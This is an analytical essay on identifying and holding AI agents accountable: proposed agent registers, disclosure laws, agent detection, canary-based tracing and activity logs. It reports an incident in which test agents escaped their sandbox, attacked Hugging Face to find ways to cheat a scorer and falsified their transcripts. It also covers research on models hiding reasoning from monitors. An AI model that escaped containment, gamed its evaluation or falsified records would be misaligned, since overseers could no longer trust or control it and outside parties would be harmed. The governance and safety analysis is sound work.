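In the United States, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a federal register of agent providers. He released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as S. 5051 on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that month that the bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Warner will have to introduce it again.

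The bill is partly a competition measure. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to let users bring an agent of their choice, so an Amazon customer could shop with an independent assistant instead of Amazon's. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent used the platform's interface for agents. The June text, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), counts as a provider even a person who runs an agent only for their own use. It also sets out what an agent owes its user:

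- It must safeguard the user's data and not use it for advertising or profiling.
- It must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations.
- It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.
- It must not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, and the second agent then owes the same duties.

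In a one-page summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls such conduct "fiduciary-like", after the loyalty that trustees legally owe. Users could not waive these protections. In setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. The provider of a booking agent that cost many travellers a few pounds each could therefore face a large fine.

The press release *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes an FTC registry for "trusted" agents, but the proposal's June text lets the FTC accept providers' own statements about themselves. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. The text does not clearly require the provider to wait for the result, so for up to six months a listing might show only that the provider had applied.

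The certification bodies could not earn most of their revenue from any single provider, but they could still earn all of it from the providers they certify. Edelman cited TRUSTe's reliance on such fees as one reason for its poor results.

Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the draft depends on technology that does not yet exist, such as reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. She thinks the draft could still work, because law can push technology forward if institutions are capable enough. A harder problem is that an agent often has to infer what its user wants. If an agent picks an expensive hotel, the FTC may struggle to tell whether it honestly misread the user's taste or made a choice that served the platform.

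A provider could also avoid registering by having its agent control the user's own browser instead of using the official interface, unless platforms can recognise and block such agents. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address these agents, which appear to the platform as the user. The Comet assistant bought a ticket on Southwest's website this way.

### Disclosure duties already in force

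Disclosure laws are further along than registers. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems used against crime. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. For most firms, the maximum fine for breaking the rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

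The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. The European Parliament's *Euroopa Parlamendi seisukoht* (2026), the Estonian version of a position adopted on 16 June, amends the Act to simplify its application. The European Commission's original proposal for those amendments did not change the duty to tell people about AI. Within Article 50, it delayed only the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market.

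California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Since 2024, Utah has required businesses that use generative AI to interact with customers to disclose this if a customer asks. A federal bill that would set disclosure duties for chatbots, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), moved from committee to the full Senate in May 2026 but is not law.

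These rules suit chatbots better than agents, because they protect a human in a conversation. They fit an agent that phones a hotel to ask about late check-in fairly well, but may not fit one that fills in an airline's booking form, since there may be no person to inform. The airline could still have good reasons to want to know that it is dealing with an agent, for instance to check whether the customer approved the purchase.

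### The argument for a register

The case for a register rests on three premises:

1. When an agent causes harm, a person or organisation has to answer for it.
2. The victim or the authorities must be able to find that person or organisation.
3. A register makes this possible.

It is hard to dispute that someone has to answer for what an agent does, since an agent instance that ran for four minutes and then closed has no money to pay compensation and no future conduct to correct. This holds even if the agent ran abroad or its user never registered it. It is less clear who should answer. Estonia's code leads to the user and Warner's register to the provider, but if hidden text on a web page made the agent buy the wrong ticket, the attacker is the main culprit. A register gives a victim someone to contact, but that contact may not be at fault.

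Counterparties can often identify the accountable party without a register. When an agent books a flight, the airline has the passenger's name and the bank knows whose account paid. A register would add more where an agent needs neither an account nor a payment, such as when it posts comments or probes a website for weaknesses. But to trace a short-lived instance, the website must have saved the instance's identifying code while it was running. If the operator is abroad, a victim may learn its name and still be unable to enforce a judgment against it. People who avoid registering are also often the ones a victim most needs to find.

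The weakest premise is that a register makes people findable. It holds only if the agent presents a code, the code is genuine and the entry is up to date. Listing every instance would mean constantly adding and deleting entries. In July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 agents that had escaped a test environment at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Registering the company instead of each agent would have avoided 700 separate entries. But the agents were experimental, so a register of consumer agents would not have covered them. Five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own.

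Foreign operators will join a national register only if they gain something from it. Warner's bill offers access to platforms with tens of millions of American customers, which is probably enough to attract them. Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, has less to offer.

When people don't register their agents, the register also becomes less useful for judging applications that have no code. Suppose an Estonian office receives 1,000 online applications. Agents send 300 of them, and 60 of those include a registration code. The office can identify those 60, but it can't assume that the other 940 came from people, because agents sent 240 of them, about a quarter. A missing code would be informative only if nearly all agents had one, or if the office could recognise agents in another way, as police can recognise a car without a number plate.

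A voluntary register is therefore most useful against carelessness. It can help an office contact someone whose agent keeps filing the same faulty form, but it will seldom help identify a fraudster.

### Anonymity, surveillance and stolen data

People often have good reasons to act online without giving their names. An employee may want to ask about whistleblower protections, and a patient may want to compare clinics. If agents become the normal way to use the web, mandatory agent registration would come close to requiring users to identify themselves.

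From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of human users who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from the company behind the Nate portal and the Cyworld social network. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding that illegal posts had not fallen significantly and that users had moved to foreign sites.

Supporters of agent registers can reply that a registration code need not reveal a name. An airline might see only that an agent is registered, and officials might need a court order to open the entry, much as with the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues propose. The law could also limit registration to actions such as payments and contracts, where the counterparty usually learns a name anyway. These limits would answer much of the objection, though a later government could remove them without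 building anything new. A disclosure duty conflicts less with anonymity, because an agent can disclose that it is an agent without revealing whom it acts for.

If an agent presents the same code everywhere, its activity can be tracked across services even if the code contains no name. The state could do this by combining the register with other services' records. Estonia's data tracker, which shows people which state bodies have viewed their data, is a partial remedy. It covers 22 databases, and agencies take part voluntarily. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) describes a separate bill that would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service.

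Liisa Pakosta, the justice minister, said that the tracker had already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. This is evidence that the tracker works and that the databases need monitoring. But people under surveillance would learn of the surveillance only after the proceedings had ended, and the tracker does not cover what private companies do with a code.

A different concern is who controls Warner's register. Goodman notes that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies, and thinks the registration requirement may rely on the FTC being more independent than it now is. The FTC could end a provider's guaranteed access to every large platform at once by striking it off the register, and a government could use that power against a company it disliked.

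A central register is also a target for theft. In 2021 a hacker downloaded about 286,000 identity photographs from an Estonian state system. The harm from a theft depends on what the register contains and what a thief can do with it. If it holds only codes and names, and services require a signature as well as a code, a thief could learn who uses agents but could not impersonate them. Warner's register would mostly contain companies, whose names are usually public. The June text would also include people who run their own agents, but it does not specify whether the public could read the register.

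## Tracing agents that carry no identifier

Signatures, tokens and registration codes help only when an agent presents them, and many agents don't. Suppose an airline notices that a visitor to its website keeps reserving seats on a flight and letting the reservations lapse, so that customers find the flight full. The airline may want to know whether the visitor is an agent (detection) and who is responsible for it (attribution). Detection is enough to block the visitor, but the airline needs attribution to get a faulty agent corrected or to claim compensation.

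Some researchers use "attribution" more loosely. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), for instance, uses it to mean identifying which agent system is visiting a website. Knowing the system does little to identify the agent's owner if a million people use it.

### Telling agents from people

Websites have long judged visitors partly by their IP addresses, because ordinary customers rarely connect from a data centre. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six web agents to test sites and found IP addresses to be an unreliable signal (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Agents running on a user's own computer had that user's address. Two services that run agents in the cloud, Browser Use and Skyvern, each connected from more than 30 networks in their standard modes, and a reputation service linked only 1–2% of their addresses to data centres.

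An IP address occasionally leads to an agent's owner. If the agent runs on a home computer, the internet provider can match the address to a subscriber. For an agent in the cloud, the address leads at best to a hosting company.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software, now stop some agents and not others. Fayolle and colleagues protected nine sites with different defences, including CAPTCHAs, and two of the six agents they tested, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got through all of them. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ten types of CAPTCHA. Average success ranged from 9% for Qwen-Max to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, and it fell when the researchers added clutter to the page or checked that the agent's actions supported its answer. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) relays an account of a Claude model that reconsidered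 the same images until the challenge expired, although it was powerful enough for Anthropic to restrict access to it. A CAPTCHA also does not reveal who owns the agent that solves it.

Websites can't reliably tell agents from people by how long a task takes. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post on a forum. Most agents finished within three minutes, but one sometimes needed ten. Typing and mouse movement were more revealing. Some agents typed with average gaps of less than a hundredth of a second between keys, and the mouse pointer jumped straight to whatever the agent clicked.

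A classifier trained on such behaviour achieved an F1 score above 0.99, where 1 means no missed agents and no false alarms. It scored between 0.63 and 0.80 on a type of task missing from its training data. Adding technical details of the browser raised that to at least 0.93. The human comparison group were all undergraduates. The researchers expect the differences to shrink as agents behave more like people.

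Detection therefore works better than the CAPTCHA results suggest, at least for a website with the right tools. Fayolle and colleagues also distinguished all six of their agents from people by combining network and browser details. But common tools are less effective than those used in research. Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, probably because that agent identified itself.

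Even perfect detection would leave the airline without a name, because one customer's copy of an agent types much like another's.

### Planting a canary

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes a way to find the owner of an agent whose model runs at a vendor, a company that operates the model on its own or rented machines and gives customers access through accounts. The airline can see what the agent does on its website but not the agent's exchanges with the model. The vendor can see those exchanges and the account behind them, but not what the agent does on the website. The paper proposes linking the agent's activity to the account with a canary, a distinctive piece of content that someone places where the agent will read it.

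1. The airline reports the problem to an authority, such as a police unit, that the vendors have already agreed to deal with.
2. The authority has the airline add a string such as "hold reference LX-8841-QPV" to the page the agent keeps visiting, and notes when the agent reads it.
3. The agent passes the page to its model, so the string enters the vendor's records.
4. The authority asks participating vendors to search for the string in sessions that were active at that time.
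5. A vendor that finds it can warn the account holder, suspend the account or, where the law allows, give the authority the account details.

The researchers classify accidental harm by whether the fault began in the agent, in its owner's instructions or in something the agent read. They classify deliberate harm by its target, such as a computer system, a person or a public debate. But the choice of canary depends on whether the owner is trying to avoid being traced. An owner who sets an agent to harass a former partner intends harm, but may never have heard of canaries.

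The other consideration is whether the authority can contact the agent.

| | The authority can contact the agent | The authority has to wait for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is not avoiding tracing | Put a random string in a reply | Put a random string in a page or file the agent will read |
| Owner alters what the agent reads | Work several canaries into the conversation | Work several canaries into content the agent needs, with an alert when it reads them |

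Waiting for the agent requires guessing where it will go next. That is easy if it returns to the same page every hour, harder if it is working through a company's staff list, and harder still if all anyone knows is the kind of organisation it targets.

The vendor finds a lexical canary, such as a random string, by searching for the exact characters. Software that rewords the text before it reaches the model can destroy the canary. A semantic canary is a feature of meaning or form, such as a speaking style, a recurring topic or a page layout. It is more likely to survive rewording, but the vendor needs a trained classifier to recognise it.

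Either kind is hardest to remove when the agent needs it for its task. For example, an agent exploring a computer system has to read file names, so an owner who strips them all out also keeps the agent from working properly.

A single semantic canary would match far too many sessions, since plenty of customers write in an angry tone. The authority therefore draws *k* canaries at random from a larger set, and the vendor reports a match only if it finds at least *m* of them. Suppose the set contains 14 canaries, the authority uses five, and the owner's software removes seven of the 14 without knowing which five are in use. If one surviving canary is enough for a match, the agent escapes in 21 of the 2,002 possible draws, about 1%. If the vendor requires two, it escapes in 266, about 13%. A higher *m* protects innocent customers but lets more agents escape.

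### How well it worked

The researchers tested three kinds of agent activity. For conversations, they generated chats and forum threads from 42 scenarios, half of them malicious. For web browsing, they planted canaries in 10,000 real web pages and processed them the way agents commonly do. For hacking, they ran an agent built on a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, on 15 practice challenges that required breaking into a website and finding a hidden code.

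| Test | Canaries planted (needed for a match) | Traced, text unaltered | Traced, text reworded | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, lexical | 1 (1) | About 100% | About 20% | About 0% |
| Chat, semantic | 20 (7) | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages, semantic | 5 (3) | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking, semantic | 5 (1) | 100% | 100% | Near 0% |

Canaries gave very good results for tracing agents whose owners aren't trying to hide. But many web agents strip a page down before passing it to the model, which can delete canaries in the page's hidden parts. Canaries in the visible text survived more than 60% of the time even under the harshest processing.

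The evidence is less conclusive for owners determined to evade tracing. In one hacking test, software that knew about the lexical canaries tried to remove them, and the agent's successes fell from 23 of 45 attempts to 4, which supports the claim that evasion damages the agent. Canaries in file names still reached the model 77% of the time. In the semantic test, however, using software to reword the text lowered the success rate only from 42% to 31%, a loss many attackers would accept. The agent and the software working against the canaries were also small models, and stronger ones might do less damage.

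Even a low error rate can produce many false matches at a vendor's scale. If 50,000 sessions were active when the agent read the canaries, a 1% error rate would flag about 500 unrelated ones. Finding no false matches in 7,000 pages is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 2,300, which would flag about 20 of the 50,000 sessions. Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor rank the matches and pass a short list to human reviewers, and they rule out fully automatic penalties. These safeguards are essential because each false match exposes an innocent customer to investigation.

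The researchers timed the search only for lexical canaries, in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. Search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, so searching a million would take about 77 times as long as searching 13,000 on the same machine. A vendor could divide the work among many machines and would need to search only the sessions active around the recorded time. Semantic search would probably take more resources, since a classifier has to process every session and the vendor has to keep suitable data ready for it.

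### What the method needs from the vendor

The vendor has to keep records long enough to search them, carry out the search honestly and not tip off the account holder. Since the authority usually does not know which vendor to ask, it needs most vendors to take part. It also needs a legal basis for asking, because the vendor would be searching the sessions of many uninvolved customers.

A successful search identifies an account, but finding the person responsible may take further steps. If the seat-reserving agent belongs to a travel company with thousands of users, the vendor may find only the company's account, and the company then needs its own records to find the user. If a sub-agent at another company read the page, the canary may appear only in that company's account. As with a register, the person identified may not be at fault.

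Canaries could still save time. A canary in the files that OpenAI's escaped agents read during the Hugging Face attack might have let OpenAI identify the agents sooner, if it had searched records of its internal tests as well as of customer sessions.

Now suppose the owner has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs the agent on a computer at home. The airline plants its canary string and the agent reads it as before, but the only record of what went into the model, if there is one, is on the owner's computer. Every vendor reports that it found nothing. The method fails, and the authority can't tell why, because a vendor that had missed the canary or deleted its records would report the same thing.

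Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their scope. They argue that even capable attackers tend to rely on vendors' models, citing a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 targets. Such examples are a skewed sample, because vendors are much more likely to discover attacks that pass through their own systems. The argument also weakens as downloadable models improve. The method does cover downloadable models that a vendor hosts, and many people use these to avoid buying hardware.

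Detection does not depend on a vendor in this way. Fayolle and colleagues ran OpenClaw on their own machines and could still distinguish it from a person. The airline could therefore block an agent running on a home computer without learning whose it was.

### Proving that a person is involved

Another approach is to have people prove that they are human, so that services need not detect every agent. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a tax office, checks each applicant and gives each person at most one credential. The check includes an offline step, such as appearing in person, because AI systems cannot pass as people offline. They also cannot forge the cryptography that protects the credential.

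When the holder joins a forum, their phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum receives the same pseudonym on every visit. Other services receive different pseudonyms, and neither the services nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms, even by pooling their records.

These credentials are most useful against one person posing as many. Someone who wants 10,000 accounts on a forum that allows one per credential would need the credentials of 10,000 people. If the forum bans a pseudonym, the same person cannot return with a new account. If the airline allowed each credential holder two unpaid reservations at a time, a single agent could not fill the flight.

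But a credential does not show who or what is using it, because a holder can log in and let an agent take over, or lend the credential to someone else. A missing credential, like a missing registration code, proves little while many people lack one. A service that requires credentials also shuts out people who cannot get them. Adler and colleagues therefore list fair access and limits on the power of issuers and services among the problems any design must solve.

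Some proposals would use credentials to vouch for agents instead of excluding them. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could show that a real person is responsible for an agent without revealing who, and *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a web in which a person vouches for every piece of software that connects to a site. An airline could then admit the booking agent and limit how many reservations its owner makes. But if the agent caused damage, the airline could not use the credential to find the owner, because the credential is designed to prevent anyone from tracing the owner.

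## Activity logs and usage records

A vendor can search for a canary only if it has kept a record of what its models read, such as an activity log. An activity log stores an agent's inputs, outputs and tool use so that someone can later reconstruct a particular event. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and need not store anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete an abusive message without keeping anyone's chats. Aggregate usage statistics combine data from many agents to show how a society uses agents, such as what share of them handle payments.

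Logs let an investigator ask questions that nobody thought of when the agent acted. A deployer that monitors its agents but stores nothing can block a £900 payment by an agent with a £200 limit, but it can't work out a week later why another agent bought a ticket for the wrong day. Monitoring catches only what someone can recognise as a problem at the time, so Chan and colleagues consider it best suited to clear rules, such as spending caps and banned tools. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

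### What a log entry holds

A useful log entry records the time, the agent instance, the principal, the tool the agent called, the input, the output, any approval, and the parent agent if another agent started this one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a fuller version called "decision–action lineage", which runs from the source data to the action's effects and has one entry for each handoff between agents.

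Suppose a customer asks for a flight to Lisbon on Friday, meaning 11 December, and receives a ticket for 18 December. As before, agent A finds the fare, agent B buys the ticket and agent C pays. A complete log might contain these five entries, each also naming the customer as principal.

| | Time | Instance (parent) | Tool and input | Output | Approval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
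| 1 | 09:14:02 | A (none) | Customer's message: "Lisbon on Friday, £200 at most" | Task created for 11 December | Customer approved the date and limit | What did the customer ask for? |
| 2 | 09:14:20 | A (none) | Fare search: London–Lisbon, 11 December | Cheapest fare £164 | None needed | Did A look for the right flight? |
| 3 | 09:14:41 | A (none) | Handoff to B: "Lisbon, Friday, up to £164" | B accepted | Within the customer's limit | What did A tell B? |
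| 4 | 09:15:03 | B (A) | Airline booking: 18 December, £161 | Ticket reserved | None requested | Which agent chose the wrong date? |
| 5 | 09:15:10 | C (B) | Card payment: £161 to the airline | Bank accepted | Within B's limit | Did anyone exceed their authority to spend? |

The customer and the search both had the right date, but A left it out of the handoff and B guessed the wrong Friday. The payment was within every limit, so a check on the amount could not have caught the mistake. The log doesn't establish whether A's company should pay for the vague instruction or B's company for the guess, but it narrows the dispute to those two companies.

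Investigating some faults would require more information. If A's memory of the customer's plans from an earlier conversation was wrong, an investigator would need a record of changes to that memory. If the operator had replaced the model overnight, the log would have to show the model's version. Chan and colleagues point out that more detailed logs are more useful but also more expensive to analyse and more invasive. They note that a deployer could record only summaries or samples for low-risk work.

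### Detecting later changes to a log

A company that expects to be blamed has a reason to edit its log. Chained hashes make this detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different fingerprint. The software includes each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one. If H is the hash function:

- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
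- h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂), and so on to h₅

Suppose A's company keeps this log and later inserts "11 December" into entry 3 to shift the blame to B. That changes h₃, which changes h₄ and h₅. Anyone who has the original h₅ can repeat the calculation and see that the results differ.

Unlike the seals on a macaroon, these hashes use no secret key, so the company could alter entry 3 and recalculate every hash from there on. The chain protects the log only if an outsider holds a hash from before the change. The company could send its latest hash to an auditor every hour, which would reveal almost nothing about the entries, but it could still alter entries added since the last hash was sent.

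Chained hashes also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything.

### What the deployer, the service and the user each miss

In practice, the five entries may be split among three companies. A's company has the first three, the ticketing company that runs B has the fourth, and the payment company has the fifth. The airline's own record of the booking request shows an ordinary purchase for 18 December.

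Chan and colleagues expect deployers' logs to be better for understanding how a tool affects an agent's overall behaviour, and tool providers' logs for understanding the effects of the tool itself. An airline, for example, could see that 300 agents booked the wrong Friday last month, which individual deployers might miss, but it couldn't see what the agents' users had asked for. Services also keep logs for their own purposes, because they use them to prevent abuse.

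The customer has the original request, the confirmation email and a bank statement, but usually no record of what happened between the request and the confirmation. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer may have the whole log and can also delete it. To combine these partial records, an investigator needs consistent timestamps and an identifier that all the companies recorded. If B's log doesn't record A as B's parent, the investigator may have to match entries by time and amount, which is unreliable when thousands of agents are buying tickets.

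### Legal duties and no-retention contracts

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor how it operates. The Act prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

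Article 19 requires a system's provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

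A flight-booking agent is probably not high-risk, so these articles would not require anyone to keep the five entries. The Act also doesn't count someone who uses an agent for private purposes as a deployer. Even for the systems the Act covers, six months may be too short. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff for a company, where bias might become visible only when someone compares years of decisions.

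AI companies have been offering business customers little or no logging. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that some cloud providers offered not to log what customers sent to language models, while still monitoring for abuse. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. By 2025, OpenAI normally kept data from business customers' software for up to 30 days, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none.

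Under these contracts, a bank could still comply with the Act by keeping its own log of what its agent did, even if the model's vendor keeps nothing. But the bank would then hold the only full record, and it has the most to lose from what that record shows. The vendor would have nothing to compare with the bank's version, and could not search old sessions for a canary.

### What usage records have shown

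The largest studies of agent use come from companies analysing their own records. For its 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic used its models to classify about a million tool calls made through its service for software developers. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

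These figures are informative about ordinary use, but they may be wrong because the classifier had to judge from the text around each call. A person might have approved a payment on a screen Anthropic never saw, or the software might have described a human check that did not exist.

Consumer agents do different work. In December 2025, researchers at Perplexity and Harvard published an analysis of hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with the Comet browser and its assistant, the agent that bought the Southwest ticket described earlier. Productivity and learning together accounted for 57% of requests to the agent. Personal use made up 55% of requests, professional use 30% and education 16%. Comet's early users had chosen an unfamiliar AI browser, so they may not resemble the people who adopt agents later.

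Researchers can also study the tools instead of the agents. Merlin Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 publicly listed tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads, and a growing share of use went to tools that change things rather than only read them. This method doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. But download counts don't measure how often agents use a tool, and many companies never publish the tools they build for themselves.

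The three studies can't be combined to describe agents in general, because they count different things among different groups. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments request comparable figures. Companies that host models could report the volume of use by industry and region, and companies that build applications could report what their applications are used for and how often they use tools. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys.

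Stein and colleagues acknowledge that such figures could reveal gaps in the market to competitors. Voluntary reporting avoids forcing companies to disclose them, but the companies that volunteer may not be typical. Neither mandatory nor voluntary reporting would capture much from people who run downloaded models on their own hardware.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested how useful logs are when the victim doesn't know whose agents are responsible. The agents were OpenAI's, and they were being run on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to be isolated, but they broke out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them cheat on the test. The companies' accounts show who noticed what,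 and from which records.

| Date | Who noticed | Record | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Alert about a scan of its research network | Staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Alert after Artifactory failed; investigators found unauthorised accounts | Took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | Security data that an AI system had sorted for suspicious patterns | Removed the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July |
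| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both | Credentials found in files that the agents had stored elsewhere | Concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident |

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in those files and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. According to OpenAI's technical report, these matches connected the two cases. Each company had held part of the evidence for days without knowing about the other part.

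In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. OpenAI conceded in a later report that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July had led staff to the agents' misuse of Artifactory, so the main failure was not recognising what the records meant, rather than a lack of records.

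Hugging Face could reconstruct the agents' actions in unusual detail, partly by luck. The agents had used a computer at another company as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. A more careful attacker might have left no logs to recover. Investigators matched the recovered logs with Hugging Face's own records. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

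Reading the logs was also difficult. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that leading commercial models refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. At that point, the company still didn't know which model had powered the attack.

### False entries and missing reasons

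OpenAI later gave outside investigators much fuller records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each one happened. Most transcripts were also missing small parts, often because the agents' environment had been reset.

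Some entries were false. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they developed ways to make the transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST". All of the cases found were small, obvious tests, though the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

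OpenAI's technical report says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors used different records. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publishing, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Either way, chained hashes would not have exposed the false entries, because the entries were already false when they were recorded. A record made by a separate system that the agent can't reach would have been more likely to expose them.

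The volume of material was also a problem. In six days, the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free. They were helped by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. Stored logs are of limited use if the only practical way to read them is to trust another agent's summary.

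The transcripts did include the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, but the same actions also fit a desire to learn how to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that this second motive was the more important one.

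Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, describes tests of how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified information out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this unprompted.

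In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A log of tool calls will still show that B booked 18 December, but it may no longer show why.

### Privacy

Privacy is the main objection to logging. Chan and colleagues observe that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of agents' activity passes through a few deployers. A government or a deployer could use the logs for surveillance unrelated to faulty agents.

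People also find other uses for stored records. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had erased. The order did not affect customers with no-retention contracts, since OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Logs can also contain passwords. Hugging Face saw an advantage in using its own model because no credentials in the attack log had to leave its systems.

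Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records someone can see and how detailed those records are. A regulator that wants to know how many agents buy plane tickets needs only a total. An airline disputing the Lisbon booking needs five entries, not the customer's other purchases. Access can range from the full collection, to pre-approved searches, to particular records that an investigator must justify requesting.

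De-identification removes names and other obvious identifiers, but the remaining data can still identify someone. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Agent logs would probably be harder to anonymise, because they can include travel dates, purchases and the text of emails.

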